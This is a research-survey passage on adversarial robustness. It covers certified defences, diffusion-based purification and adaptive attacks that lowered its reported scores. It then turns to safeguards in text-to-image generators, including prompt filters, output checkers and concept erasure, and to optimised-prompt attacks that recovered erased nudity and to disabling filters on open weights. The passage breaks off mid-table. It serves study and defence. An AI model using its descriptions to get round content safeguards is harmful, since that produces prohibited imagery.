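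A network can be trained against attacks in several norms at once, but this may lower clean accuracy further. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) used two networks with the same architecture. The one trained for L1 alone correctly classified 87.06% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the one trained for L1, L2 and L-infinity correctly classified 81.74%.

Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well networks handle natural disturbances such as blur, noise and bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against L-infinity attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Averaged over many kinds of disturbance, adversarially trained networks often do better than ordinary ones. A WideResNet-70-16 scored 82.82% when trained against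 L-infinity attacks and 88.23% when trained against L2 attacks, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network, but the WideResNet was larger and had extra training data. On ImageNet, a network trained against L-infinity attacks scored 36.09%, below the 39.48% of an ordinary one.

Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit with their geometric masks. The ResNet-50 networks they trained on masked pictures could handle masks of other shapes but not masks in new colours.

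## Certified robustness and purification with diffusion models

A stronger attack can lower the measured robustness of an adversarially trained network, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof of robustness. Purification is meant to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. Researchers have used diffusion models for both because these models learn to remove noise from images.

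### Bounds computed through the network

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide methods that directly certify a network into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. In 2019, no exact method could handle networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units). A conservative method either proves that an image is safe or gives no answer, which may happen even when the image is safe.

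Some conservative methods pass ranges of values through the network. Suppose an attacker can set a pixel x anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and one layer computes x and 1 − x. Both results lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the next layer adds them, the sum is always 1, but the two ranges only show that it lies between 0.8 and 1.2, because they leave out the fact that one value falls as the other rises. Such errors build up over many layers until the ranges for the logits are too wide to prove anything. Cohen and colleagues write that nobody had made such methods work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

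Other methods bound how much a network can magnify a change to its input. For an ordinary network such as AlexNet, these bounds are far too loose to be useful, but a designer can build every layer so that it never magnifies a change. In such a 1-Lipschitz network, an input change of L2 size d moves the logit vector by a distance of at most d. At worst, the correct class's logit falls by d/√2 and a rival's rises by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by √2·d. A lead of 0.4 therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same for any L2 change up to about 0.28.

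This check takes a single pass through the network. Prach and Lampert consider 1-Lipschitz networks the most practical way to obtain guarantees, but say that robust networks still perform far worse than one might hope, even on simple datasets. Quite different designs also reach similar robust accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network. Their method, randomised smoothing, turns any base classifier into a new, smoothed classifier:

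1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Classify each noisy copy with the base classifier.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer under every change with an L2 size below

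R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A clearer vote gives a larger radius. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.16, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.13.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, and if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the votes change most if the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the leading class keeps a share of

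Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.5 can lower that share from 90% to 61% at worst. The change must reach size 0.64 before the share can fall to 50%, where the class may lose its majority.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. Earlier researchers had proved smaller radii for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues show that their radius is the largest provable from p_A and p_B alone.

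The guarantee covers only changes much smaller than the noise. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 size of about 97, while a typical certified radius is 0.5. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values moves each by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Confidence, computation and accuracy

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They then use this bound for p_A and one minus the bound for p_B. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance that the returned radius is too large.

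Sampling also reduces the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier assigns 90,000 of 100,000 copies to the leading class, the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 90 of 100 copies, it is about 0.38. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. An attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain by changing an image by just under the certified radius, where the leading class may have only a very narrow majority.

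More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

### A ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. This avoided retraining the classifier, but certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

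Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. During training, a diffusion model receives images of the form

√α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

and learns to recover the original. The value of α falls from stage to stage as the noise increases. To remove noise of standard deviation σ, Carlini and colleagues pick the stage at which (1 − α)/α = σ². For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8.

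They run the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. The usual step-by-step process produces sharper pictures but adds fresh noise at every step, and the model can then invent details that belong to another class. (A later test in the same paper found that a step-by-step process without fresh noise gave higher accuracy than a single pass, at the cost of 35 runs of the model.)

The method reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy was 82.8%. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, below the best earlier result of 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original. They also used only 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which makes large radii harder to certify.

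Training on many noise levels seems to explain much of the diffusion model's advantage over specialised denoisers. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, a classifier recognised 60.1% of images when the denoiser was trained only at the test's noise level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

Certified accuracy also depends on the classifier. At a radius of 0.5, a WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. A transformer pretrained on a larger dataset reached 63.0%. Further training on denoised images raised the WideResNet to 63.8% and the transformer to 65.5%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses the mismatch between the images a classifier has learned from and those the denoiser produces.

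Certification remains slow. On an A100 processor, the CIFAR-10 system handles 825 noisy copies per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images would take one processor two weeks.

On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, the best system from Carlini and colleagues has 65.5% certified accuracy, while the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench has 84.97% accuracy under attack. The certified figure is a lower bound on the first system's robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the second's. The adversarially trained network may be more robust, or attacks may have missed some of its weaknesses. The certified figure dates from 2022, and later methods may have improved on it.

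### DiffPure

Diffusion models can also clean an image without certifying a radius of robustness. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, runs the diffusion model step by step to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier without taking a majority vote.

The noise is meant to mask the attacker's change. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs a tenth of the full noise process, which in a common setup adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 0.06 on that scale, roughly a fifth as much. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images less alike. But too much noise erases the object, so the designer has to compromise.

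Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't require retraining the classifier or choosing an attack in advance. Nie and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 89.02% clean accuracy. The best comparable adversarially trained network without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy.

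### How later evaluations lowered the figures

DiffPure can obfuscate gradients in several ways. It is random, and computing its exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which ordinarily means keeping all the intermediate results in memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) cites this randomness and memory use, along with vanishing and exploding gradients, as reasons why automated attacks had failed against diffusion purification.

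Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shorter surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that its gradient fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate and tests the resulting images on the full defence. Using PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used adjoint gradients.

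*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed the gradient of the full process by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the others. The main CIFAR-10 evaluations at 8/255 gave these results.

| Evaluation | Source of the gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, BPDA | a simple stand-in for the purification step | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% |
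| Lee and Kim, PGD | shorter surrogate process | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, PGD | full process | 45.83% |

The first three rows use the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Li and colleagues compare their result with 71.29% and 51.13%, the earlier figures for a larger classifier. Doubling the number of attack steps or random draws did not lower their result further. With only 512 test images, differences of one or two points mean little, but the drop of about 25 points from the original claim is too large to be chance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients averaged over the randomness and found DiffPure weaker than claimed.

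Measured accuracy depended on the choice of attack as well as the gradients. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for testing diffusion purification.

Nie and colleagues found that randomness in the denoising steps raised robust accuracy from 39.86% to 70.64%. Under the attack by Li and colleagues, robust accuracy was 45.83% with this randomness and 41.21% without it. Most of the apparent benefit probably came from the difficulty of attacking a random defence.

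A weak test can even make a harmful design choice look harmless. GDMP, another purification method, steers the denoising towards the input to preserve its content. Under BPDA, its accuracy was about 75% with or without this guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, its accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one form of guidance and 6.88% with another. The input contains the attacker's perturbation, so steering towards the input probably brings some of the perturbation back.

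### The protection that remained

DiffPure still gives a classifier considerable protection. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 45.83%, close to the 44.04% of Mądry's original network, while an undefended network scores zero. But the best adversarially trained network reaches 73.71%.

The results for smaller L2 changes held up better. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45% with their stronger attack. Both figures are higher than the certified 65.5% at the same budget, but neither is guaranteed, and an attack using full gradients might lower them.

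DiffPure may also be more useful against changes the defender did not expect. Nie and colleagues tested it on spatial distortions, which shift parts of an image slightly. It kept 55.0% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for a network trained only against L-infinity attacks. These figures come from the original, weaker evaluation. However, Li and colleagues also found that purification worked much better than adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot handle corrupted colours and is too slow for real-time use.

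Adding purification to an adversarially trained network can make it less robust. In Lee and Kim's test, one such network's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with DiffPure's usual amount of noise, and to 52.97% with twice as many noise steps. Nie and colleagues had earlier reported that the combination improved robustness under AutoAttack.

### How defenders have responded

Lee and Kim proposed cleaning each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from DiffPure's 46.84% to 55.82%, still about 10 points below a comparable adversarially trained network under PGD. The eight rounds use 470 denoising steps, and the defence combines ten complete runs, so each image needs 4,700 steps. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls the computation required for repeated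 denoising a critical bottleneck for practical use.

Li and colleagues changed the diffusion model itself. They argue that DiffPure's noise does not make attacked images similar enough to clean ones for a standard diffusion model to restore them. Their version, ADBM, learns from noisy adversarial examples and their clean originals. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, with similar clean accuracy. The gain is modest, and the defender again has to generate adversarial examples for training. Part of purification's original appeal was that it avoided this step.

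*Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) proposes a defence that relies on more randomness, and reports gains of more than 9 points over an earlier purification method under PGD. Because DiffPure lost so much of its original score, this kind of defence needs testing with full gradients averaged over many draws.

Attacks have also moved beyond the usual norms. DiffBreak, introduced by Kassis and colleagues in 2025, makes smooth, large-scale changes and uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep the picture looking similar. Such changes resemble natural variation, so a denoiser tends to leave them in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a defence that denoises in a single step. This does not contradict the certificates from randomised smoothing, which cover only L2 changes within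 the stated radius. *TARO* also proposes a new purification method and reports that it withstands DiffBreak much better, but that result comes from the method's developers.

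## Safety mechanisms in text-to-image models and what changes for the attacker

DiffPure uses a diffusion model to protect a classifier, but in a text-to-image generator the diffusion model itself needs protection. Its operator wants it to draw almost anything a user describes, with exceptions such as sexual images or imitations of a living artist. An attacker tries to obtain one of these prohibited images. The attacker's prompt doesn't have to resemble a harmless one, and the image has no correct label, so only some of the methods developed for classifiers still apply.

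### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator that many safety studies use. Running a diffusion model on full-size pictures is slow, so this model works on a compressed version called the latent. An autoencoder converts between the two, with one network to compress pictures and another to restore them. If it shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions.

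Generation has five steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, called embeddings, one for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. The program fills a latent with random noise.
3. A noise predictor estimates how much of the latent is noise, given the embeddings and the current stage.
4. The program removes part of the estimated noise and returns to step 3, often dozens of times.
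5. A decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, turns the finished latent into a picture in a single pass.

The prompt influences the noise predictor through cross-attention layers. For each position in the latent, these layers compute a score for every token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The position then receives information from the tokens in proportion to their weights, so the part of the picture where a hat belongs can draw mainly on the word "hat".

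To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, most generators exaggerate the prompt's effect. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the usual method. During training, the program randomly leaves out some of the prompts, so the same network learns to predict noise with and without one. Let e(z, c) be the noise it predicts for latent z with prompt c, and e(z) its prediction without a prompt. During generation, the program uses

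e(z) + α · (e(z, c) − e(z))

where α is greater than 1. If the network predicts 0.20 for one value of the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it, α = 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

Newer generators follow the same sequence of steps with different parts. Stable Diffusion's first text encoder, which reads at most 77 tokens, came from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) notes that later models use larger text encoders and replace the original noise predictor, a U-Net, with a transformer. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, for example, is an open-weight transformer with 32 billion parameters. It is a flow-matching model, which predicts the direction in which the latent should move rather than the noise it contains.

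### Safeguards at each stage

Developers can intervene before, during or after generation.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Can a user with the weights switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | before training | no, but further training can add the content |
| Concept erasure | in the weights, after training | no, but the user can try to evade or reverse it |
| Prompt filter | before the text encoder | yes |
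| Steering | during denoising | yes |
| Output checker | after the decoder | yes |

Filtering the training data of an existing model takes a lot of computation because the developer has to train the model again. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from their data and spent 150,000 processor-hours on training. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, many of which contain no explicit terms. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

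Even perfect filtering of the training data could not prevent every unwanted picture, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, give the example of a child drinking beer. A developer would have no reason to remove a photograph just because it shows a child or a beer. Developers still filter their data, and Black Forest Labs says in its *Training Data Disclosure* that it takes steps to remove harmful and illegal content.

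A prompt filter refuses or rewrites a request before generation starts. It may use a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier. Because it examines only the words of the prompt, it can block a harmless request or miss a prompt that produces a forbidden picture without naming what it shows.

Steering changes the denoising steps without changing the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion, the best-known method, makes an additional noise prediction for the unwanted content and moves the latent away from that content. Mansi and colleagues write that steering methods make generation several times slower and are very sensitive to their settings.

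### How an output checker decides

The checker supplied with Stable Diffusion examines the finished picture. As *DiffGuard* (2024) explains, it computes the picture's CLIP embedding and compares this with 17 fixed vectors, each representing a sensitive concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

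The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The checker blacks out the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the picture's embedding is (3, 4) and two concept vectors are (4, 3) and (1, 0). The cosine similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 3/5 = 0.60. If the thresholds are 0.97 and 0.50, the checker blocks the picture because of the second concept, although the picture is closer to the first.

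Lowering a threshold catches more forbidden pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) judged the built-in checker suitable for warning users but too prone to false positives for measuring results.

The developers published the 17 vectors without saying which concepts they represent. According to their model card, reproduced on DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page, they hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find the filter's mistakes, and it doesn't stop an attacker from testing pictures on a downloaded copy.

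### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues developed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which retrains part of the noise predictor to steer its output away from a chosen concept. The retraining needs no images, only a short description such as "nudity" or an artist's name.

They first define what the erased model should generate. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces image x, and P(c|x) the probability that x shows concept c. The erased model should produce x with a probability proportional to

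P(x) / P(c|x)^η

where η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model produces only two images, equally often, and that the concept has a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With η = 1, the first image's share falls from 50% to 10%. With η = 3, it falls to about 0.14%.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a real generator. But a diffusion model's noise predictions correspond, up to a scale factor, to the slope of the log-probability, so Gandikota and colleagues could use Bayes' rule to turn the formula into a target for the noise predictor:

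target = e*(z) − η · (e*(z, c) − e*(z))

The star marks a frozen copy of the original model. The difference in brackets also appears in the guidance formula, but here it has the opposite sign. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the training loss as the squared distance between the new model's prediction and this target:

|e(z, c) − target|²

In the earlier example, the original model predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Naming the concept now steers the picture away from it, and guidance magnifies this effect. If the prediction without the prompt stays at 0.20, α = 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95.

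In each training step, the new model partly denoises a latent for the concept's description. The frozen copy then makes one prediction with the description and one without. The training program combines these two predictions into a target and adjusts the new model's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 such steps on one latent each, which took a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

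The result depends on which weights the program adjusts. Changing only the cross-attention layers mainly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits removing an artist's style. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers instead, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. With η = 1, the number of images with exposed body parts on the same 4,703 prompts fell 83%, from 796 to 134.

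Stronger erasure (a higher η) does more damage to images of other things. Erasure reduced nudity by 88% at η = 3 and by 92% at η = 10. A classifier's accuracy on generated pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7% at η = 1, 14% at η = 3 and 34% at η = 10.

None of these prompts came from an attacker trying to defeat the erasure, so the 83% is closer to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent their method even with access to the weights. But *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) points out that later attacks recovered erased concepts. The basic objective is still used as a baseline, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models.

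### What remains when the weights are public

Prompt filters, steering and output checkers are separate code that runs alongside the model's networks. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave this code out, and Gandikota and colleagues note that users easily disabled Stable Diffusion's checker. Yin and colleagues point out that filters leave the model's internal knowledge unchanged, so removing them restores the full range of images the model can generate.

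Data filtering and erasure affect the model's weights, so to get around them a user has to find an input that still produces the forbidden content or train the model further. Either may not be difficult, but it takes more than deleting a few lines of code.

By its own figures, Black Forest Labs (2026) reduced its models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% through additional training before release. The company also says that standard moderation can eliminate most, if not all, of the remaining vulnerabilities for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The additional training affects every copy of the weights, at least until someone modifies them, but moderation protects only services whose operators use it.

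On a hosted service, the user cannot remove any safeguard and sees only the finished picture or a refusal. The operator can notice repeated attempts. A single prompt must get past the prompt filter, make the model draw the content, and produce a picture that the output checker accepts.

### How the problem differs from image classification

| | Image classification | Text-to-image generation |
|---|---|---|
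| What the attacker may change | the pixels of a given image | the whole prompt, and with the weights also the embeddings, the starting noise or the model |
| Small budget | usually, such as 8/255 in L-infinity | usually none |
| Success | a wrong label | a picture with forbidden content |
| Who judges | a comparison with the known label | a detector, another model or people |
| Assumed access | usually the full weights | anything from a prompt box to the full weights |
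| Discrete input | almost continuous, with 256 levels per value | words are discrete, embeddings are continuous |

The limit on perturbation size disappears because classifiers and image generators have different safety requirements. When an attacker changes a photograph of a cat to fool a classifier, the result must still show a cat, and a small perturbation norm roughly ensures this. If the attacker replaced the photograph with one of a dog, the label "dog" would be correct and the attack would achieve nothing. A generator should not produce a forbidden picture for any prompt, so the attacker's prompt doesn't need to resemble any other prompt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

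Without a perturbation budget, the number of attempts matters more. If a prompt produces a forbidden picture from 2% of random starting points, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success. An attack success rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of prompts and starting points the attacker could try.

Access to the weights also matters more for a generator than for a classifier, because an attacker can retrain a generator to produce the picture they want. Retraining a classifier to make mistakes would only ruin the attacker's own copy.

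### Which methods still work

An attacker who has the model's weights can still use gradient search. As in PGD, they calculate how a small change to the embeddings would affect the model's predictions, then follow the gradient. Embeddings found this way usually don't correspond to real words, and Yin and colleagues note that searching for actual prompts requires other strategies. A successful attack on embeddings therefore shows that the model can still produce the concept, but not that a user could get it by typing a prompt.

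Many of these searches minimise an average over random noise and denoising stages, much like the averages in Expectation over Transformation. Yin and colleagues found that estimating this average from few samples produced adversarial embeddings that captured the erased concept less accurately. A developer who tests with few samples to save computation may therefore overestimate how well the erasure works.

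The evidence in these debates that attacks transfer between models comes mainly from language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe how attacks developed on open models also worked on proprietary ones. Some providers soon blocked those attacks, but outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or had only gained another filter. Attacks could plausibly transfer between image generators that share a text encoder, but a shared encoder does not guarantee it.

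Defences still need adaptive tests, which Mansi and colleagues include alongside tests with a static adversary. However, if an unlimited attack fails on a generator, that is no longer a clear sign of obfuscated gradients. The search may be weak, or the concept may really be gone from the model.

Certificates based on a norm offer little help. A developer could apply randomised smoothing to an output checker and prove that no small change to a particular picture would change how the checker classifies it, but the attacker can request a different picture with the same forbidden content, far outside the certified radius.

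An output checker gives the defender an advantage that the detectors Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 did not have. Those detectors had to recognise tiny changes to otherwise ordinary images, while an output checker looks for content that people can see, which the attacker cannot hide completely without losing what they wanted. Schwinn and colleagues point to strong results from filters on the inputs and outputs of language models. This doesn't make a checker reliable, since it is also a neural network and makes errors.

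### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

Researchers usually rely on automatic judges to decide whether a generated picture is unsafe. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses NudeNet, a nudity detector, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. It also uses Q16, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of prompt embeddings and flags the picture unless the closest match is the prompt for safe content.

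Success rates from Schramowski's paper and from Gandikota and colleagues' paper are not directly comparable, even though both used the NudeNet detector, because different counting rules can give different results for the same pictures. Schramowski counted a picture as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet detected exposed genitalia. Gandikota and colleagues also counted other exposed body parts. They found that NudeNet often reported male genitalia where there were none, and checked those cases by hand.

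A defence can also make the same mistakes as the judge that scores it. Yin and colleagues train their erasure method on similarities between CLIP embeddings, and Mansi and colleagues use CLIP to decide which weights to change. If the judge also relies on CLIP, that overlap may partly explain a good score. Rando and colleagues warn of the same problem in language models, where a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail on the prompts that the judge gets wrong.

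### The debate over what to measure

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their cases all concern language models, but much of the argument also applies to image generators.

The goals of safety mechanisms are hard to define, most clearly for concept erasure. Removing the influence of one training example means making the model behave as if it had never seen that example. Nobody has an equally exact definition of removing a concept, which may appear in countless examples and overlap with things the model should keep.

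The goal of erasing a concept can be vague, as it is for artistic style. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Other genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, and works by similar human artists averaged 3.16. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21 before erasure and 1.12 after, so the method clearly removed something. But if people can hardly tell an artist's work from that of a similar artist, it is unclear how different a picture must look before the style counts as erased.

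The second claim, that the problems are harder to solve, seems somewhat weaker for images. Rando and colleagues base it partly on text being hard to optimise, where attacks written by people still outperform automatic ones. Image generators also take text, but a tester with the weights can search the continuous text embeddings and score the result with the model's denoising error. But principled defences remain just as hard to design when nobody can list the attacks they must withstand.

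Hosted systems add to the evaluation difficulties already described. Operators can change a model or its filters without announcing it, so a later test may not examine the same system. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may fail less often on average, but they see hardly any improvement in worst-case security.

They discuss the opposing view that safety might be easier than classification, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that a user can divide a harmful request into harmless parts. A picture of a child drinking beer is similarly difficult, since a safeguard must recognise the combination and still allow pictures of children and pictures of beer.

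Schwinn and colleagues describe the two papers as complementary. They agree on most of the difficulties and concentrate on a remedy, which is to study smaller problems with objectives that anyone can measure. They propose:

- testing one narrow kind of output at a time, so that researchers don't combine copyright, fairness and toxicity in a single score;
- giving attacks a goal that is known to be achievable, such as making a model reveal a key it was trained to withhold;
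- using open models, fixed versions and public leaderboards, so that others can repeat the tests.

Erasing ordinary objects comes close to such a test for image generators. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten ImageNet classes, one at a time, and used an ordinary classifier to judge 500 pictures per class. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2% before erasure. Recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The test is easy to repeat and shows both incomplete erasure and damage to other concepts. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures, because the model had sometimes removed the crosses and kept the building.

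Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that success on a simplified task may create false confidence. Networks trained to withstand norm-bounded changes could still fail when colours or weather changed. Likewise, unlearning that reliably removes golf balls from a generator may not remove nudity, which can appear in many more forms and attracts more determined attackers. Object tests can rule out methods that fail even on easy concepts, but developers still have to test for harmful images directly before claiming protection against them.

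## Testing and strengthening concept erasure

Gandikota and colleagues tested Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) with prompts that weren't written to defeat it. Other researchers then searched for prompts that would defeat it, which raised the share of prompts that produced nudity from 20% to 76%. Developers responded by including this search in the erasure process, much as Mądry and colleagues had included attacks in training. The resulting models resist known attacks better, but many draw ordinary scenes less accurately.

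### What optimised prompts recovered

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, built a benchmark for versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased. They assumed a white-box attacker who can read the model's weights but does not change them. The attacker adds a short string to a prompt, so the result is still text that anyone could type.

The benchmark covers harmful content (nudity, violence and illegal activity), Van Gogh's painting style, and four object classes. NudeNet and Q16 detect the harmful content, and two other classifiers identify painting styles and objects.

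The UnlearnDiffAtk attack uses the fact that a diffusion model can also act as a classifier. If someone adds noise to a picture of a church, the model usually predicts that noise more accurately when the prompt mentions a church than when it mentions a dog. If these are the only two prompts, both equally likely beforehand, and their average errors are 1 and 2, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The attack takes a picture of the erased content and uses gradients to search for a prompt that lowers the erased model's error on that picture.

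Another attack, Prompting4Debugging (P4D), compares the erased model's predictions with the original model's, so the attacker needs both models. UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased model and a suitable picture, which may come from the internet or another generator. Using pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4 only lowered its success rate for nudity from 76.05% to 73.94%.

The nudity test used 142 prompts. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20.42% of them (29 prompts) still produced nudity from the ESD model without any attack. The figure rose to 76.05% (108 prompts) with UnlearnDiffAtk and 69.71% with P4D. Both attack success rates include the prompts that needed no attack.

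The table compares ESD with Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method, on 50 prompts per row. For style, Zhang and colleagues measured success in two ways: whether the classifier ranked Van Gogh first, and whether it ranked him in the top three.

| Erased concept | ESD, original prompts | ESD, optimised | Forget-Me-Not, original prompts | Forget-Me-Not, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
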